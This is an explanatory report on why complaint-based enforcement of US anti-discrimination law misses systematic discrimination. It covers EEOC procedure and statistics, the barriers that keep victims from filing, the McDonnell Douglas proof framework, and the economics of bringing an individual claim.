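# Why complaint-based enforcement of US anti-discrimination law misses systematic discrimination, and what automated audits could detect

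## The laws, the two kinds of discrimination and who enforces them

US anti-discrimination law forbids employers, landlords, lenders and others from basing certain decisions on protected characteristics, which are traits specified by statute, such as race, sex or age. Congress passed the main prohibitions between 1964 and 1974 and left much of their enforcement to the people harmed by discrimination. Someone who suspects discrimination complains, an agency investigates, and occasionally a lawsuit follows. In *Strengthening accountability for discrimination*, Yang and Liu (2021) argue that this reliance on complaints is at the root of the law's failures in the workplace. Jenny Yang previously chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that receives and investigates complaints of job discrimination.

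### The four main statutes

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin (Back 2020, *The Civil Rights Act of 1964*, Congressional Research Service). It covers employment decisions from hiring to dismissal, including pay and promotion, and applies to private employers, governments, unions and employment agencies. Private employers with fewer than 15 workers are exempt, which Yang and Liu say leaves out many domestic workers and migrant workers on small farms. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 protects workers aged 40 and over from age discrimination. Later statutes cover disability and genetic information.

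Housing has its own law, the Fair Housing Act, which Congress passed as Title VIII of the Civil Rights Act of 1968. It covers the sale, rental and financing of homes. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) lists seven protected characteristics: race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status (chiefly having children) and national origin.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars lenders from discriminating by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age or income from public assistance. It covers business loans as well as consumer credit (National Consumer Law Center, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*), though borrowers often miss this. A mortgage application falls under both this act and the Fair Housing Act.

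### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, as when a landlord tells a Black caller that an apartment is taken and shows it to a white caller an hour later.

Disparate impact is harm to a protected group from a neutral-looking practice that lacks sufficient justification, whatever the intent. *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) gives the example of a stockroom that hires only people at least six feet tall, a rule that applies to everyone but excludes far more women than men. The employer may defend the rule by showing that workers need the height to reach the shelves, and the applicants may answer that a step stool would do. The Supreme Court first accepted this theory in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, where a power company's job criteria disproportionately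 screened out Black applicants without predicting who would do the work well. Congress added the theory to Title VII in 1991. A plaintiff must show more than a statistical imbalance and identify the practice that causes it.

Economists also distinguish between taste-based discrimination, in which employers dislike a group, and statistical discrimination, in which they use group membership to guess at something else, such as productivity. The distinction hardly matters in law. A lender that marks down Black applicants because it believes Black borrowers default more often has still treated them differently because of race, even if it bears them no ill will. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) therefore set out to measure disparate treatment "however motivated".

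Unconscious bias also fits this definition, though less clearly. If a manager would have decided differently for a white applicant with the same résumé, race made the difference, whether or not the manager noticed. Title VII prohibits discrimination "because of" a protected trait, and Yang and Liu read the Supreme Court's decision in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) as requiring only that the employer treated the worker differently on a protected basis, regardless of state of mind. They concede that many courts have also required evidence of "intent" in the sense of hostility. In a 2015 housing case, which the California Civil Rights Department (2026) quotes, the Supreme Court valued disparate-impact claims partly because they reach "unconscious prejudices and disguised animus that escape easy classification as disparate treatment". Unconscious bias that changes a decision is therefore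 disparate treatment by the statute's terms, but a plaintiff may struggle to convince a court of that. Whether courts require hostility matters for testing, because an experiment that varies only the applicant's race can show that race changed the outcome but can reveal almost nothing about why.

Disparate impact has always had critics, who argue that it burdens decision-makers who cannot know in advance which policies will produce a disparity and did not create the social conditions behind it. Justice Scalia added that employers anxious to avoid liability might start making decisions by race. New Haven, Connecticut, did something close to this when it threw out the results of firefighter promotion exams because of their effect on Black and Hispanic candidates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court sided with the firefighters who sued, all but one of them white, because the city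 lacked strong evidence that the exams were unjustified. Defenders of disparate impact answer that it exposes hidden motives and removes what remains of past discrimination.

Since 2025 the federal government has taken the critics' side. An executive order of that year told agencies to "deprioritize" disparate-impact enforcement, and the changes that followed differ in legal force:

- **Jobs.** The EEOC planned to close nearly all charges resting on disparate impact alone by September 30, 2025, leaving the workers to sue on their own, according to an internal memorandum that Paretti (2025), in *EEOC to Close Investigations of Disparate Impact Discrimination*, describes. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines violate the Constitution.
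- **Credit.** The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, adopted a rule in April 2026 that denies any disparate-impact liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It took effect on July 21.
- **Housing.** HUD proposed in January 2026 to delete its disparate-impact regulations. The proposal was still pending in late summer, as Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and Unfair Discrimination Enforcement* (2026) records.

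None of this repeals a statute. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution* (2026) notes that the Justice Department's opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims. But anyone who uncovers an unjustified disparate impact in late 2026 will probably have to take it to a private lawyer or a state rather than a federal agency. Federal agencies, states and private lawyers can all still pursue disparate treatment.

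### Who can bring a case

Individuals can sue under all four statutes. A worker or job applicant usually has to file a charge, a formal complaint to the EEOC or its state counterpart, before suing. People can sue directly under the housing and credit laws.

Private organizations matter most in housing. Local nonprofits handle the vast majority of the country's housing complaints, according to the *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) from the National Fair Housing Alliance, which leads a coalition of these groups. Together with the Justice Department, they processed 20,805 complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 in 2024. The alliance warns against reading this as a drop in discrimination, because federal attempts to cut off funding had forced some groups to close temporarily and most to reduce services. The 2025 figure is also not a national total. It excludes complaints handled by HUD, which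 refused to give the alliance its data for the first time since the series began in 1996, and by the state and local agencies that HUD helps to fund.

At the federal level, the EEOC handles employment discrimination and can sue private employers. The Justice Department sues state and local governments over their treatment of workers, and it brings housing and lending cases where it suspects a pattern of discrimination. HUD investigates housing complaints. The CFPB and the banking regulators police lenders.

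States also have their own anti-discrimination laws and enforcement agencies, and some are moving in the opposite direction from the federal government. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules for jobs, housing and lending in December 2025, according to Sheppard Mullin's *New Jersey AG Announces Comprehensive Disparate Impact Rules*. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance, welcomed by NFHA (2026), affirming that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil-rights protections. States' independence is limited in housing, where local agencies depend on HUD to certify that their laws are equivalent to the federal one. In September 2025, HUD issued guidance threatening to revoke those certifications, and fifteen states and the District of Columbia sued over it in March 2026, according to Orrick's *Coalition of state attorneys general seek to block HUD's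 fair housing policy* (2026).

### How employment enforcement came to rest on complaints

*The Political Development of Job Discrimination Litigation, 1963–1976* (Farhang, 2009) shows that the civil-rights advocates who lobbied for Title VII asked for an agency modeled on the National Labor Relations Board, which hears labor disputes itself and issues orders, and wanted no private lawsuits at all. An early version of the bill gave the EEOC "cease and desist" authority, the power to order an employer to stop. President Kennedy traded that power away in 1963 to keep Republican votes, according to an anniversary history by the EEOC. The bill's supporters made further concessions in the Senate, where opponents could block the whole Civil Rights Act by filibuster. Farhang credits a pivotal group of conservative Republicans with replacing the administrative model with private lawsuits and incentives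 to bring them.

When the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) opened in 1965, it could receive complaints, investigate them and "conciliate", or try to persuade the employer to settle, but it could not sue. If conciliation failed, the worker could sue without the commission. The commission could also refer evidence of a wider pattern of discrimination to the Justice Department. The EEOC's *Pre 1965* describes these limits and calls them perhaps the most serious compromise in the act.

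Congress held new hearings in 1971 and decided that conciliation and voluntary compliance had not worked. Senate liberals again wanted the EEOC to have cease-and-desist powers, while Southern senators wanted it to have no enforcement power. *Court Views Equal Opportunity Act Broadly*, a newspaper report of the time, describes the outcome as a middle ground that the Nixon administration supported. The Equal Employment Opportunity Act of 1972 let the EEOC sue private employers, unions and employment agencies, and bring pattern-or-practice cases, which allege that a defendant discriminates as a regular practice. It also lowered the size threshold from 25 employees to 15 and extended Title VII to public employers, according to the EEOC's *The 1970s*.

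Both times, Congress withheld from the EEOC the power to decide a case against a private employer, so the agency must either persuade the employer or convince a judge. *Private Rights and Private Actions*, a law-school article on Title VII's enforcement, calls withholding this power a sharp break with the state fair-employment laws of the period.

The 1964 bargain doesn't fully explain the complaint model. The labor board that the advocates admired also waits for someone to file a charge, so their version would have changed who decides a case more than how it starts. From the start, Title VII also let members of the commission open a case themselves, through a commissioner's charge, without a worker's complaint, and the 1972 amendments made that easier. But complaints came in faster than the agency could deal with them, and by 1977 it had 94,700 unresolved charges.

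### Waiting for complaints and looking for patterns

Enforcement is reactive when it begins with an individual's complaint and proactive when it begins with an agency or outside tester looking for violations. The EEOC has legal authority for both, and in 2005 it set up a task force to examine how well it was using its proactive authority. The task force (EEOC 2006) reported that members of the public filed virtually all of the roughly 80,000 charges the agency received each year, and that most of those charges alleged a wrong to one person. Staff typically followed the individual allegation. The task force concluded that the agency "does not consistently and proactively identify systemic discrimination". By the EEOC's own assessment, it had built the capacity to pursue systemic cases in every district by 2016.

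The task force defined systemic cases as "pattern or practice, policy and/or class cases" in which the conduct at issue has "a broad impact on an industry, profession, company, or geographic location". That definition is for sorting a caseload, whereas systematic discrimination describes conduct. It is a decision-maker's stable tendency, across many decisions, to treat groups differently or to disadvantage one without justification. The two mostly overlap, but a landlord with a dozen apartments who turns away every family with children discriminates systematically even if the effect on the local housing market isn't broad.

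A tendency of this kind can be nearly impossible for any one applicant to detect. Kline and colleagues sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest US employers and found that a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points, from a base of roughly one in four. At that rate, about 770 of every 1,000 applications under distinctively Black names get no reply. On net, about 21 of those would have got one under a distinctively white name, and the other 749 or so would have got no reply under either name. No applicant among the 770 can tell which group they belong to, and a complaint from any of them would probably be mistaken about the cause, although the employers' conduct as a whole is unlawful on its face. The task force had already observed, without giving figures, that people often do not know they were denied a job because of an unlawful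 criterion.

Someone who sends many matched applications can compare the responses and detect discrimination that no single applicant could see, and software has made sending them cheap. How much of the discrimination that complaints miss could such audits find? How sure could anyone be that a particular employer, landlord or lender discriminates, and what could a court or an agency then do about it?

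## How a complaint becomes a case, and why most never start

Suppose a Black applicant with a good résumé applies for a warehouse job, hears nothing for three weeks and then gets a form rejection. She suspects her race had something to do with it. To pursue a claim under Title VII, she has to file a charge with the EEOC.

### From suspicion to court

According to the EEOC's *Time Limits For Filing A Charge*, a rejected applicant has 180 days from the day of the discrimination to file a charge, or 300 if a state or local agency enforces a law against the same kind of discrimination. (For age discrimination, the longer deadline applies only if there is a state law and a state agency that enforces it.) Many employers never tell applicants that a job has gone to someone else, so part of that time may pass before she has reason to suspect discrimination.

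A complainant starts with an inquiry, almost always online, and an EEOC employee interviews her. If she then files a charge, the agency notifies the employer within 10 days, as the EEOC's *What You Can Expect After You File a Charge* explains. The agency will close the charge early if she missed the deadline, if the laws it enforces don't cover her claim, or if it thinks it probably can't determine whether the employer broke the law. Under its 2025 policy, it also closes most charges that rest on disparate impact alone.

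The EEOC may offer mediation, in which a neutral mediator helps the two sides look for a settlement but doesn't decide who is right. Both sides must agree to mediation, which usually takes less than three months. If mediation fails or never happens, an investigator normally asks the employer for a written answer, called a position statement, and gives the applicant 30 days to respond. The investigator can also interview witnesses and request documents, and the agency can issue a subpoena if the employer refuses to cooperate. An investigation takes about 10 months on average. It is often the first chance for anyone outside the company to find out who else applied and who got the job, but a rejected applicant has to make her accusation before it begins.

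If the EEOC finds "reasonable cause" to believe that the employer discriminated, it must first try to negotiate a settlement through a confidential process called conciliation. If that fails, the agency either sues or leaves the applicant to sue on her own, as it does when it finds no reasonable cause.

In either case she receives a notice of right to sue, and she then has 90 days to file a lawsuit, according to the EEOC's *Filing a Lawsuit*. She can demand the notice 180 days after filing her charge, but the agency advises against asking for it if she wants the investigation to continue. Age discrimination claims don't require a notice, and a worker can sue 60 days after filing the charge.

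### The numbers at each step

The EEOC's *FY 2027 Agency Performance Plan and FY 2025 Agency Performance Report* gives the latest full set of figures, which cover the year ending September 30, 2025.

| Step | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|
| Inquiries to field offices | 269,755 |
| New charges | 88,201 |
| Mediations | 11,346, of which 7,929 succeeded |
| Charges resolved, including some from earlier years | 90,743 |
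| Share of those with an outcome favorable to the worker | 17.5%, or about 15,900 charges |
| Success rate of conciliations | 34.5% |
| New EEOC lawsuits over discrimination | 94 |
| Money for workers before any lawsuit | $528 million for 13,351 people |
| Money for workers from EEOC lawsuits | $27 million for 2,505 people |

The agency's headline total for the year is higher, $660 million for 17,680 people, because it includes $104.6 million for 1,824 federal employees and applicants, who complain through a separate process. The total excludes money workers won in their own lawsuits.

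The EEOC received about three inquiries for every charge. Some inquiries were presumably about problems that the discrimination laws don't cover, so the difference doesn't show how many valid complaints people gave up on.

An outcome "favorable to the worker" is usually a settlement rather than a finding that the employer discriminated. According to the EEOC's *All Charge Data* (2020), 15.6% of charges resolved in fiscal 2019 ended favorably. In about four-fifths of those, the worker settled during the process or withdrew the charge in return for some benefit. The agency found reasonable cause in only about 3% of all resolved charges, and conciliation then failed in most of that 3%.

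The EEOC closed another 14.8% of that year's charges for administrative reasons, such as a missed deadline or a worker's request to go straight to court, and the remaining 69.5% with a finding of no reasonable cause. By the agency's definition, a no-cause finding means that the evidence it obtained led it to believe that discrimination did not occur, but does not certify that the employer complied with the law. The figure therefore does not prove that seven in ten complaints are unfounded. An investigator often has little to go on beyond one rejection and a plausible explanation from the employer, whether or not race made the difference.

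Nobody seems to know how many charges become private lawsuits. In their study of sexual-harassment charges from 2012 to 2016, McCann, Tomaskovic-Devey and Badgett cite one estimate that 17% of race charges lead to a suit by the worker and another that fewer than 1% do.

Most people also receive less than the totals suggest. The $528 million averages nearly $40,000 a person, but a few large settlements can raise an average like that. An analysis of 683,419 cases from 2012 to 2016, summarized in The Conversation, found that workers received money in 12% of them and that the median payment was $8,500.

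### The housing route

A renter turned away by a landlord has an easier path to court. The Fair Housing Act lets her sue within two years without first complaining to an agency. She can also complain to HUD within one year. HUD refers the complaint to a certified state or local agency if one exists. Otherwise, HUD investigates it, aiming to finish within 100 days, while trying to get the two sides to settle. If HUD finds reasonable cause, the case goes before an administrative law judge unless either side chooses federal court, where the Justice Department argues it on the renter's behalf. The Act thus gives HUD something close to the administrative power that Congress refused to give the EEOC over private employers.

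Most people with a housing complaint go to a local nonprofit instead. Nonprofits handled about three-quarters of the 32,321 complaints that the National Fair Housing Alliance counted in 2024. These groups can often send testers to the same landlord while the apartment is still on the market. A rejected job applicant rarely has anyone who can check a suspicion so quickly.

### Who drops out before the first step

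The applicant in the example at least suspected discrimination, but most people in her position have no particular reason to. They know their own qualifications and their own result, but not who else applied, how the employer ranked them or who got the job. Yang and Liu call this an information asymmetry and count it among the main reasons complaint-based enforcement fails.

Surveys miss victims who suspect nothing, because respondents can report only the discrimination they think they experienced. Even among people who think an employer discriminated against them, few file a charge. In the 2016 General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, 9% of respondents said they had experienced discrimination at work in the previous five years, according to Tomaskovic-Devey and McCann. They also cite earlier research estimating that less than 1% of victims file a charge.

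That looks too low for discrimination in general. About 150 million Americans had jobs in 2016. If 9% of them believed an employer had discriminated against them, that is roughly 13.5 million people. The 683,419 cases from about the same five years amount to one for every 20 of them, so even on this more generous estimate, some 95% did not file. The calculation is crude, because some people file more than once and not all of the survey's respondents were employed.

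Sexual harassment has the widest known gap between the number of workers affected and the number who file charges, and the figure of less than 1% comes partly from research on it. McCann and colleagues estimate from survey answers that about 5.1 million workers a year experience what they regard as sexual harassment at work. Between a quarter and two-fifths of them tell a supervisor, a union or human resources. An average of 9,242 a year filed charges, so 99.8% did not.

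Many people cite this number, and they often read too much into it. The survey counted unwanted sexual behavior that respondents perceived as harassment. A legal claim also requires either a threat to someone's job or conduct that is severe or repeated, so an unknown share of the 5.1 million had no claim. Yang and Liu attribute the 99.8% to fear of retaliation or career damage. McCann and colleagues give a longer list of reasons, including problems that the employer resolved, lack of money or time, and not understanding the law.

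Knowledge of the law probably varies a good deal, and that affects where charges come from. Tomaskovic-Devey and McCann found that women in New Mexico filed 85 sex-discrimination charges per 100,000 workers a year, compared with 14 in neighboring Utah. Black workers filed 719 race charges per 100,000 in Iowa and 65 in New York. Disability accounted for only 3% of the discrimination that people reported in the survey but 27% of charges. Tomaskovic-Devey and McCann suggest that disabled workers may be more aware of their rights or have better access to the law. Another possible reason is that a disabled worker who is refused a different schedule knows exactly what the employer did.

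Employers in New Mexico may in fact discriminate more than employers in Utah. Tomaskovic-Devey and McCann lean towards that explanation for the few states with high rates of many kinds of charge, because they found that workers there were no more likely than others to have lawyers or win benefits. But they call the comparison exploratory, and they had no direct measure of how well workers knew their rights. An agency that used charge counts to decide where to look for discrimination would partly be measuring which workers know how to complain.

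### Fear of retaliation

Current employees usually know more than rejected applicants, because they can see how their manager treats others. They also have more to lose, and the employer normally learns of a charge within days. Retaliation against someone who complains is itself illegal, and it is the most common allegation the EEOC receives. Workers alleged it in 42,301 charges in fiscal 2024, or 47.8% of the total, according to the law firm NT Lakis.

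Two analyses of charges from 2012 to 2016 suggest that the fear of complaining is reasonable, though neither can show how much harm complaining causes. The larger one, published in The Conversation, found that at least 63% of workers who filed eventually lost their jobs and about 40% reported retaliation. Among workers who filed sexual-harassment charges, McCann and colleagues found that 64% lost their jobs and 68% reported retaliation.

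Many of these workers filed a charge because their employer had already fired them, so the job losses don't show that filing gets most people fired. The retaliation figures count workers' allegations, whether or not the EEOC confirmed them. McCann and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether employers retaliated after the formal charge or after an earlier internal complaint. Separating these effects would require comparing workers who complained with similar workers who had the same grievance and kept quiet, but charge records contain only the first group.

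A worker deciding whether to come forward doesn't have that comparison either. She can see that most people who filed ended up without the job and that only about one in eight got any money. She might reasonably decide to look for another job and say nothing.

### Why the system hears more about firing than hiring

In 1966, discrimination charges about hiring outnumbered those about firing by 50%, according to John Donohue and Peter Siegelman's *The Changing Nature of Employment Discrimination Litigation* (1991). By 1985, charges about firing outnumbered those about hiring by more than six to one.

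Donohue and Siegelman thought this was partly a sign of the law's success. As employers stopped excluding women and Black workers outright, many more of them held jobs they could be fired from. A fired worker also has more reason to pursue a claim than a rejected applicant, because she has lost a wage she was earning and can compare her treatment with her colleagues'.

Donohue and Siegelman argued that a law enforced mainly through complaints about firing might discourage employers from hiring the groups it protects. An employer who turns away a Black applicant runs little risk of a complaint, but hiring and later firing the same person carries more risk. They described the possible effect as small, and the argument depends on employers weighing these risks when they hire.

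It is surprisingly hard to say what the balance is now. The tables in the EEOC's *Enforcement and Litigation Statistics* run to fiscal 2025 and sort charges by protected characteristic, statute and outcome, but apart from harassment and unequal pay they don't show what the employer allegedly did. The partial figures all point the same way:

- Circa, a firm that sells recruitment-compliance services, drew on older EEOC tables to report 5,900 charges about hiring in fiscal 2018. The agency received 76,418 charges that year, so hiring featured in at most 8% of them.
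- Firing was the most common issue in Title VII charges in fiscal 2014, as Insurance Journal (2015) reported.
- In an undated table from Iowa, *Complaints Filed By Incident*, 37.3% of complaints involve termination and 8.2% a failure to hire, a ratio of about four and a half to one.
- Of the 94 discrimination suits that the EEOC filed in fiscal 2025, 64 involved firing, or treatment bad enough to force someone out, and 16 involved hiring.

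The Iowa table covers one state, and the EEOC chooses which cases to take to court, so neither ratio is a national estimate. But together with the hiring count, they make it very likely that complaints about firing still outnumber complaints about hiring.

The larger number of charges over firing doesn't mean that employers discriminate more when they fire than when they hire. Employers turn away far more people than they dismiss, so they have many more chances to discriminate in hiring. Perhaps hiring has become fairer than firing, or perhaps rejected applicants can't tell when they have been discriminated against. The number of charges would be about the same either way. Kline and colleagues' experiment shows that at least some of the missing complaints reflect real discrimination.

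### What complaints do well

Complaints get money to people who were harmed, often without a lawsuit, and some also change how an employer behaves. The EEOC reports that 99% of its conciliation agreements in fiscal 2025 included non-monetary relief aimed at the problem. But few charges reach conciliation, and the analysis in The Conversation found changes in workplace practices in only 7% of cases.

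People inside a company also know things that outsiders can't observe. The EEOC's *Fiscal Year 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2025) describes a suit against Security Engineers, a security contractor in Alabama, over alleged instructions not to select or schedule women for guard posts. The company settled for $1.6 million. The agency also sued the retailer Kane's Furniture, alleging that recruiters expressly screened women out, and that case settled for more than $1.4 million. Someone who sent matched applications to either company might have noticed that women got fewer offers, but would not have learned whether anyone had ordered it.

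Much unlawful treatment also happens after hiring, where audits that use fictitious applicants can't detect it. In a sexual harassment case, for example, the evidence has to come from the people who were there. A jury awarded more than $2 million to a parts clerk at the airline SkyWest after hearing about the sexual comments that her male coworkers and at least one manager made to her.

Applicants can sometimes supply this kind of evidence too. In August 2025 the EEOC obtained $217,500 from Logic Staffing, a firm in Washington State, to resolve claims that it refused to hire a Muslim applicant after he asked about time off for Friday prayers. He could see what followed his question, whereas an applicant who sends in a résumé and never hears back has no such exchange to cite.

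## What one person must prove, and what it costs

Suppose the rejected warehouse applicant files her charge, waits for the investigation to end and receives a notice of right to sue. In court she must show that the employer more likely than not turned her down because of her race. Applicants seldom have an email in which a manager admits this, so most rely on circumstantial evidence. Courts usually assess such evidence with the three-step test from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green*, a 1973 Supreme Court decision about a Black mechanic whom an aircraft manufacturer refused to rehire.

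### The three steps

The applicant must first make a prima facie case, the showing required before the employer has to answer. The Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026) lists four usual elements: she has a protected trait, she was qualified, the employer acted against her, and it treated someone without the trait better. She has most of this evidence in her résumé, the job advertisement and the rejection email. She may not know who got the job, but courts also accept proof that the employer kept looking for people with her qualifications. The Supreme Court's *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025) repeats an older description of this burden as "not onerous".

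The employer, which holds all the evidence at this step, must then give a legitimate reason for rejecting her. It has to produce some evidence of that reason but doesn't have to persuade anyone that it is true. A manager's sworn statement that the people invited to interview had more forklift experience would be enough. So would a recruiter's statement that she read only the first 200 of 800 applications.

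Finally, the applicant must show that the stated reason is a pretext, or cover, for discrimination. She can persuade the court that race was the more likely motive or show that the employer's explanation isn't credible. To challenge the forklift explanation, she would want the other candidates' applications, the recruiter's notes and a log of which applications anyone opened. The employer also holds all of these, but her lawyer can demand them in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant records and answer questions under oath. She might learn that two white interviewees had never driven a forklift, or that the manager gave the EEOC a different explanation.

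A rejected applicant who sues must first get as far as discovery. Since *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), federal judges have dismissed lawsuits whose opening complaint lacks enough facts to make the claim plausible. An applicant who dealt only with a web form may have few facts to include beyond her race, her qualifications and the rejection.

After discovery, the employer will usually ask for summary judgment, which ends the case if no reasonable jury could find for the applicant. The two sides therefore often argue over pretext in written filings to a judge. A jury that disbelieves the employer's explanation may infer discrimination but doesn't have to, as the Supreme Court held in *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993). The applicant bears the burden of persuasion throughout.

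### *Ames* and the attempts to discard the test

Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, worked for the agency that runs Ohio's juvenile prisons. In 2019 the agency chose a lesbian candidate for a promotion Ames wanted, then demoted Ames and gave her old job to a gay man. The federal appeals court for the region thought her prima facie case was otherwise "easy to make". But it also required her to show "background circumstances", such as a statistical pattern, suggesting that the agency was the unusual employer that discriminates against a majority.

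The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that extra requirement in June 2025, because Title VII protects "any individual" and sets no higher standard for members of a majority. Five federal appeals courts had imposed the rule or a similar one. The justices did not decide whether the agency had discriminated against Ames, and they left the second and third steps unchanged. The Congressional Research Service therefore expects the ruling to remove a barrier at the start of such cases without making them more likely to succeed at trial.

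Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, went further. He wrote that the three-step test has no basis in Title VII's text. He also wrote that judges designed it for weighing evidence at trial, and that some now use it at summary judgment to require more of plaintiffs than the ordinary rules do. The majority had assumed, without deciding, that the test applies at that stage. Thomas told lower courts they were free to proceed without the test.

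Several workers have since asked the Court to discard or narrow the test, without success:

- In December 2025 the Court declined to hear *Huber v. Westar Foods*, on whether judges have gone too far in making plaintiffs disprove the employer's explanation, according to Constangy's *The erosion of McDonnell Douglas*.
- On January 12, 2026, it turned down Julio Licinio, who had asked it to overrule *McDonnell Douglas* outright. It did not even require the other side to respond, as JD Supra's *The U.S. Supreme Court Rejects the Opportunity to Overturn McDonnell Douglas* notes.
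- In May it refused a case on the test's "continued viability", as Mealey's' *High Court Rejects Cases On Union Authority, McDonnell Douglas, DEI Bias, More* (2026) reports.
- In October it refused a similar request from a Black career counselor, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*.

Two more petitions, *Shelton* and *Laughlin*, were due for the justices' conference on September 28, according to Law360's *Justices Get Chance To Tackle Growing Criticism Of Bias Test*. When the Court agrees to decide a question, it normally holds other petitions that raise it, so the October refusal suggests that the Court had not agreed to hear either case.

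In *Shelton*, a Black police officer says his employer fired him because of his race, and the employer points to rap videos he posted online. In his petition, he asks whether a worker must disprove the employer's reason when Title VII recognizes that a decision can have more than one motive, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Potential castaway part 2 the McDonnell Douglas doctrine*. For example, the warehouse recruiter's explanation about forklift experience could be true even if the recruiter also marked the applicant down for being Black.

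The Fourth and Tenth Circuit appeals courts have already relaxed the pretext requirement, citing Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, but district courts are divided, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workers Chip Away at Decades-Old Workplace Bias Test in Courts*. The change should get more workers to a jury, but it mainly helps those who already have some evidence that race played a part. A rejected applicant still has to get that evidence from the employer.

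### Why a real pattern proves little about one rejection

Even perfect knowledge of an employer's overall conduct may not be enough for one person to prove their case. For example, an employer might contact about 25% of white applicants and 23% of equally qualified Black applicants, roughly the rates in Kline and colleagues' experiment on large employers. The gap before rounding is 2.1 percentage points. If everyone knows that these rates are exact and that race alone explains the difference, then the employer certainly discriminates.

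At these rates, 770 of every 1,000 Black applicants hear nothing, and race costs the group 21 contacts: 230 people hear from the employer, while about 251 would have heard under distinctively white names. For a Black applicant who heard nothing, the probability that race was the reason is

21 ÷ 770 ≈ 2.7%, or about 3%.

"More likely than not" means a probability above 50%. A court that knew only these rates would have to conclude that any particular applicant would probably have heard nothing even without discrimination.

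The calculation assumes that no Black applicant gained a contact because of race. But the gap measures only the net loss, and some recruiters at the same company might favor Black applicants. If 10 people gained a contact that way, 31 must have lost one, and the probability rises to 4%. It can't exceed 251 ÷ 770, or about 33%, because only the 251 people who would have been contacted under white names had a contact to lose.

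The problem can remain even when discrimination is more blatant. Suppose the employer contacted 25% of white applicants and none of its 1,000 Black applicants. Of those 1,000, 250 would have heard back if they were white, so each could show only a 25% chance that race made the difference. In general, if an employer contacts fewer than half of its white applicants, a Black applicant can never prove from contact rates alone that race was more likely than not the reason they got no reply. This is the usual situation, because most large employers ignore most applications.

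An applicant needs evidence about her own case. In the original example, the odds that she wasn't contacted because of her race start at 21 to 749, or about 1 to 36. To reach even odds, she needs evidence that is about 36 times as likely to exist if race made the difference as if it didn't. An email from the recruiter about her name might be that strong. An excellent résumé can still leave her well short of even odds. If employers contacted 90% of white applicants with her qualifications and 88% of Black ones, 12 in every 100 Black applicants would hear nothing, and race would be the reason in two of those 12 cases, or 17%.

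Courts don't require this arithmetic, and a jury may infer discrimination from an employer's false explanation without putting a number on it. Since 1991, Title VII has also had a more generous test, under which a plaintiff can prove a violation by showing that race was a "motivating factor", even if other factors contributed. If the recruiter marked down every Black applicant, race may have been a factor in far more than 21 of the 770 rejections. But when an employer proves that it would have rejected an applicant anyway, as it could for the other 749, the court can declare a violation and award lawyers' fees but cannot award damages or the job.

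### What a rejected applicant's claim is worth

Most workers can't pay a lawyer by the hour, so they need one who will work for a share of the proceeds, often about a third. That lawyer therefore has to estimate how much the case might bring in.

The basic remedy is back pay, which is the wages the applicant would have earned minus what she earned, or reasonably could have earned, elsewhere. Suppose the warehouse job paid $20 an hour, and she spent three months unemployed before finding work at $18. If the court rules two years after the rejection, she has lost $10,400 from the months without work and $7,280 from the lower wage afterwards, or $17,680 in total. A lawyer who received a third of that, about $5,900, for 200 hours of work would earn less than $30 an hour, even if victory were certain and there were no other costs.

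Other costs usually include a court reporter for witness interviews under oath and someone's time to go through the employer's records. Showing that the rejection fits a pattern may also require a statistician, whose bill could easily exceed the back pay. The employer has costs too, often larger ones, which gives it a reason to settle. But it can usually spread them over many cases or insure against them, while the applicant's lawyer has to finance this case and may get nothing back.

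A plaintiff can also seek compensatory damages, for harms such as emotional distress, and punitive damages. Title VII caps the two together according to the number of people the employer has:

| Employees | Maximum compensatory and punitive damages |
|---|---|
| 15–100 | $50,000 |
| 101–200 | $100,000 |
| 201–500 | $200,000 |
| More than 500 | $300,000 |

The cap does not apply to back pay. Congress set the cap amounts in 1991 and has never raised them, so inflation has cut their value by more than half. The law forbids judges to tell the jury about them, which is one reason verdicts can be misleading. For example, the award of more than $2 million to the SkyWest parts clerk was several times the maximum for even the largest employer.

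Workers alleging race discrimination can avoid the caps by suing under Section 1981, a civil-rights statute from 1866 that bans race discrimination in contracts, including employment. It sets no limit on damages and doesn't require filing a charge. But in *Comcast Corp. v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff suing under it must show that she would have been treated differently but for her race, which the 3% example suggests is very hard to prove. Federal law offers no such alternative for sex discrimination claims, or for religious discrimination claims that don't also involve race or ancestry.

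Congress tried to make small cases worthwhile by letting courts order a losing employer to pay the worker's legal fees, including expert fees. A lawyer who works 200 hours at $400 an hour would receive $80,000 after a win. But with a one-in-five chance of winning, the expected fee is only $16,000, or $80 an hour. In a settlement, the fee is negotiated along with the worker's payment, and an employer facing $17,680 in back pay has little reason to offer several times that amount.

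These wages, hours and fees are illustrative, and a different job could change the result. Many lawyers would take the case of an executive who lost a $250,000 salary and can't find comparable work. They might also take the case of a fired worker with years of good performance reviews and colleagues willing to testify. Someone rejected for an entry-level job usually has a small wage loss, few witnesses and little to tell a jury about how the employer treated her.

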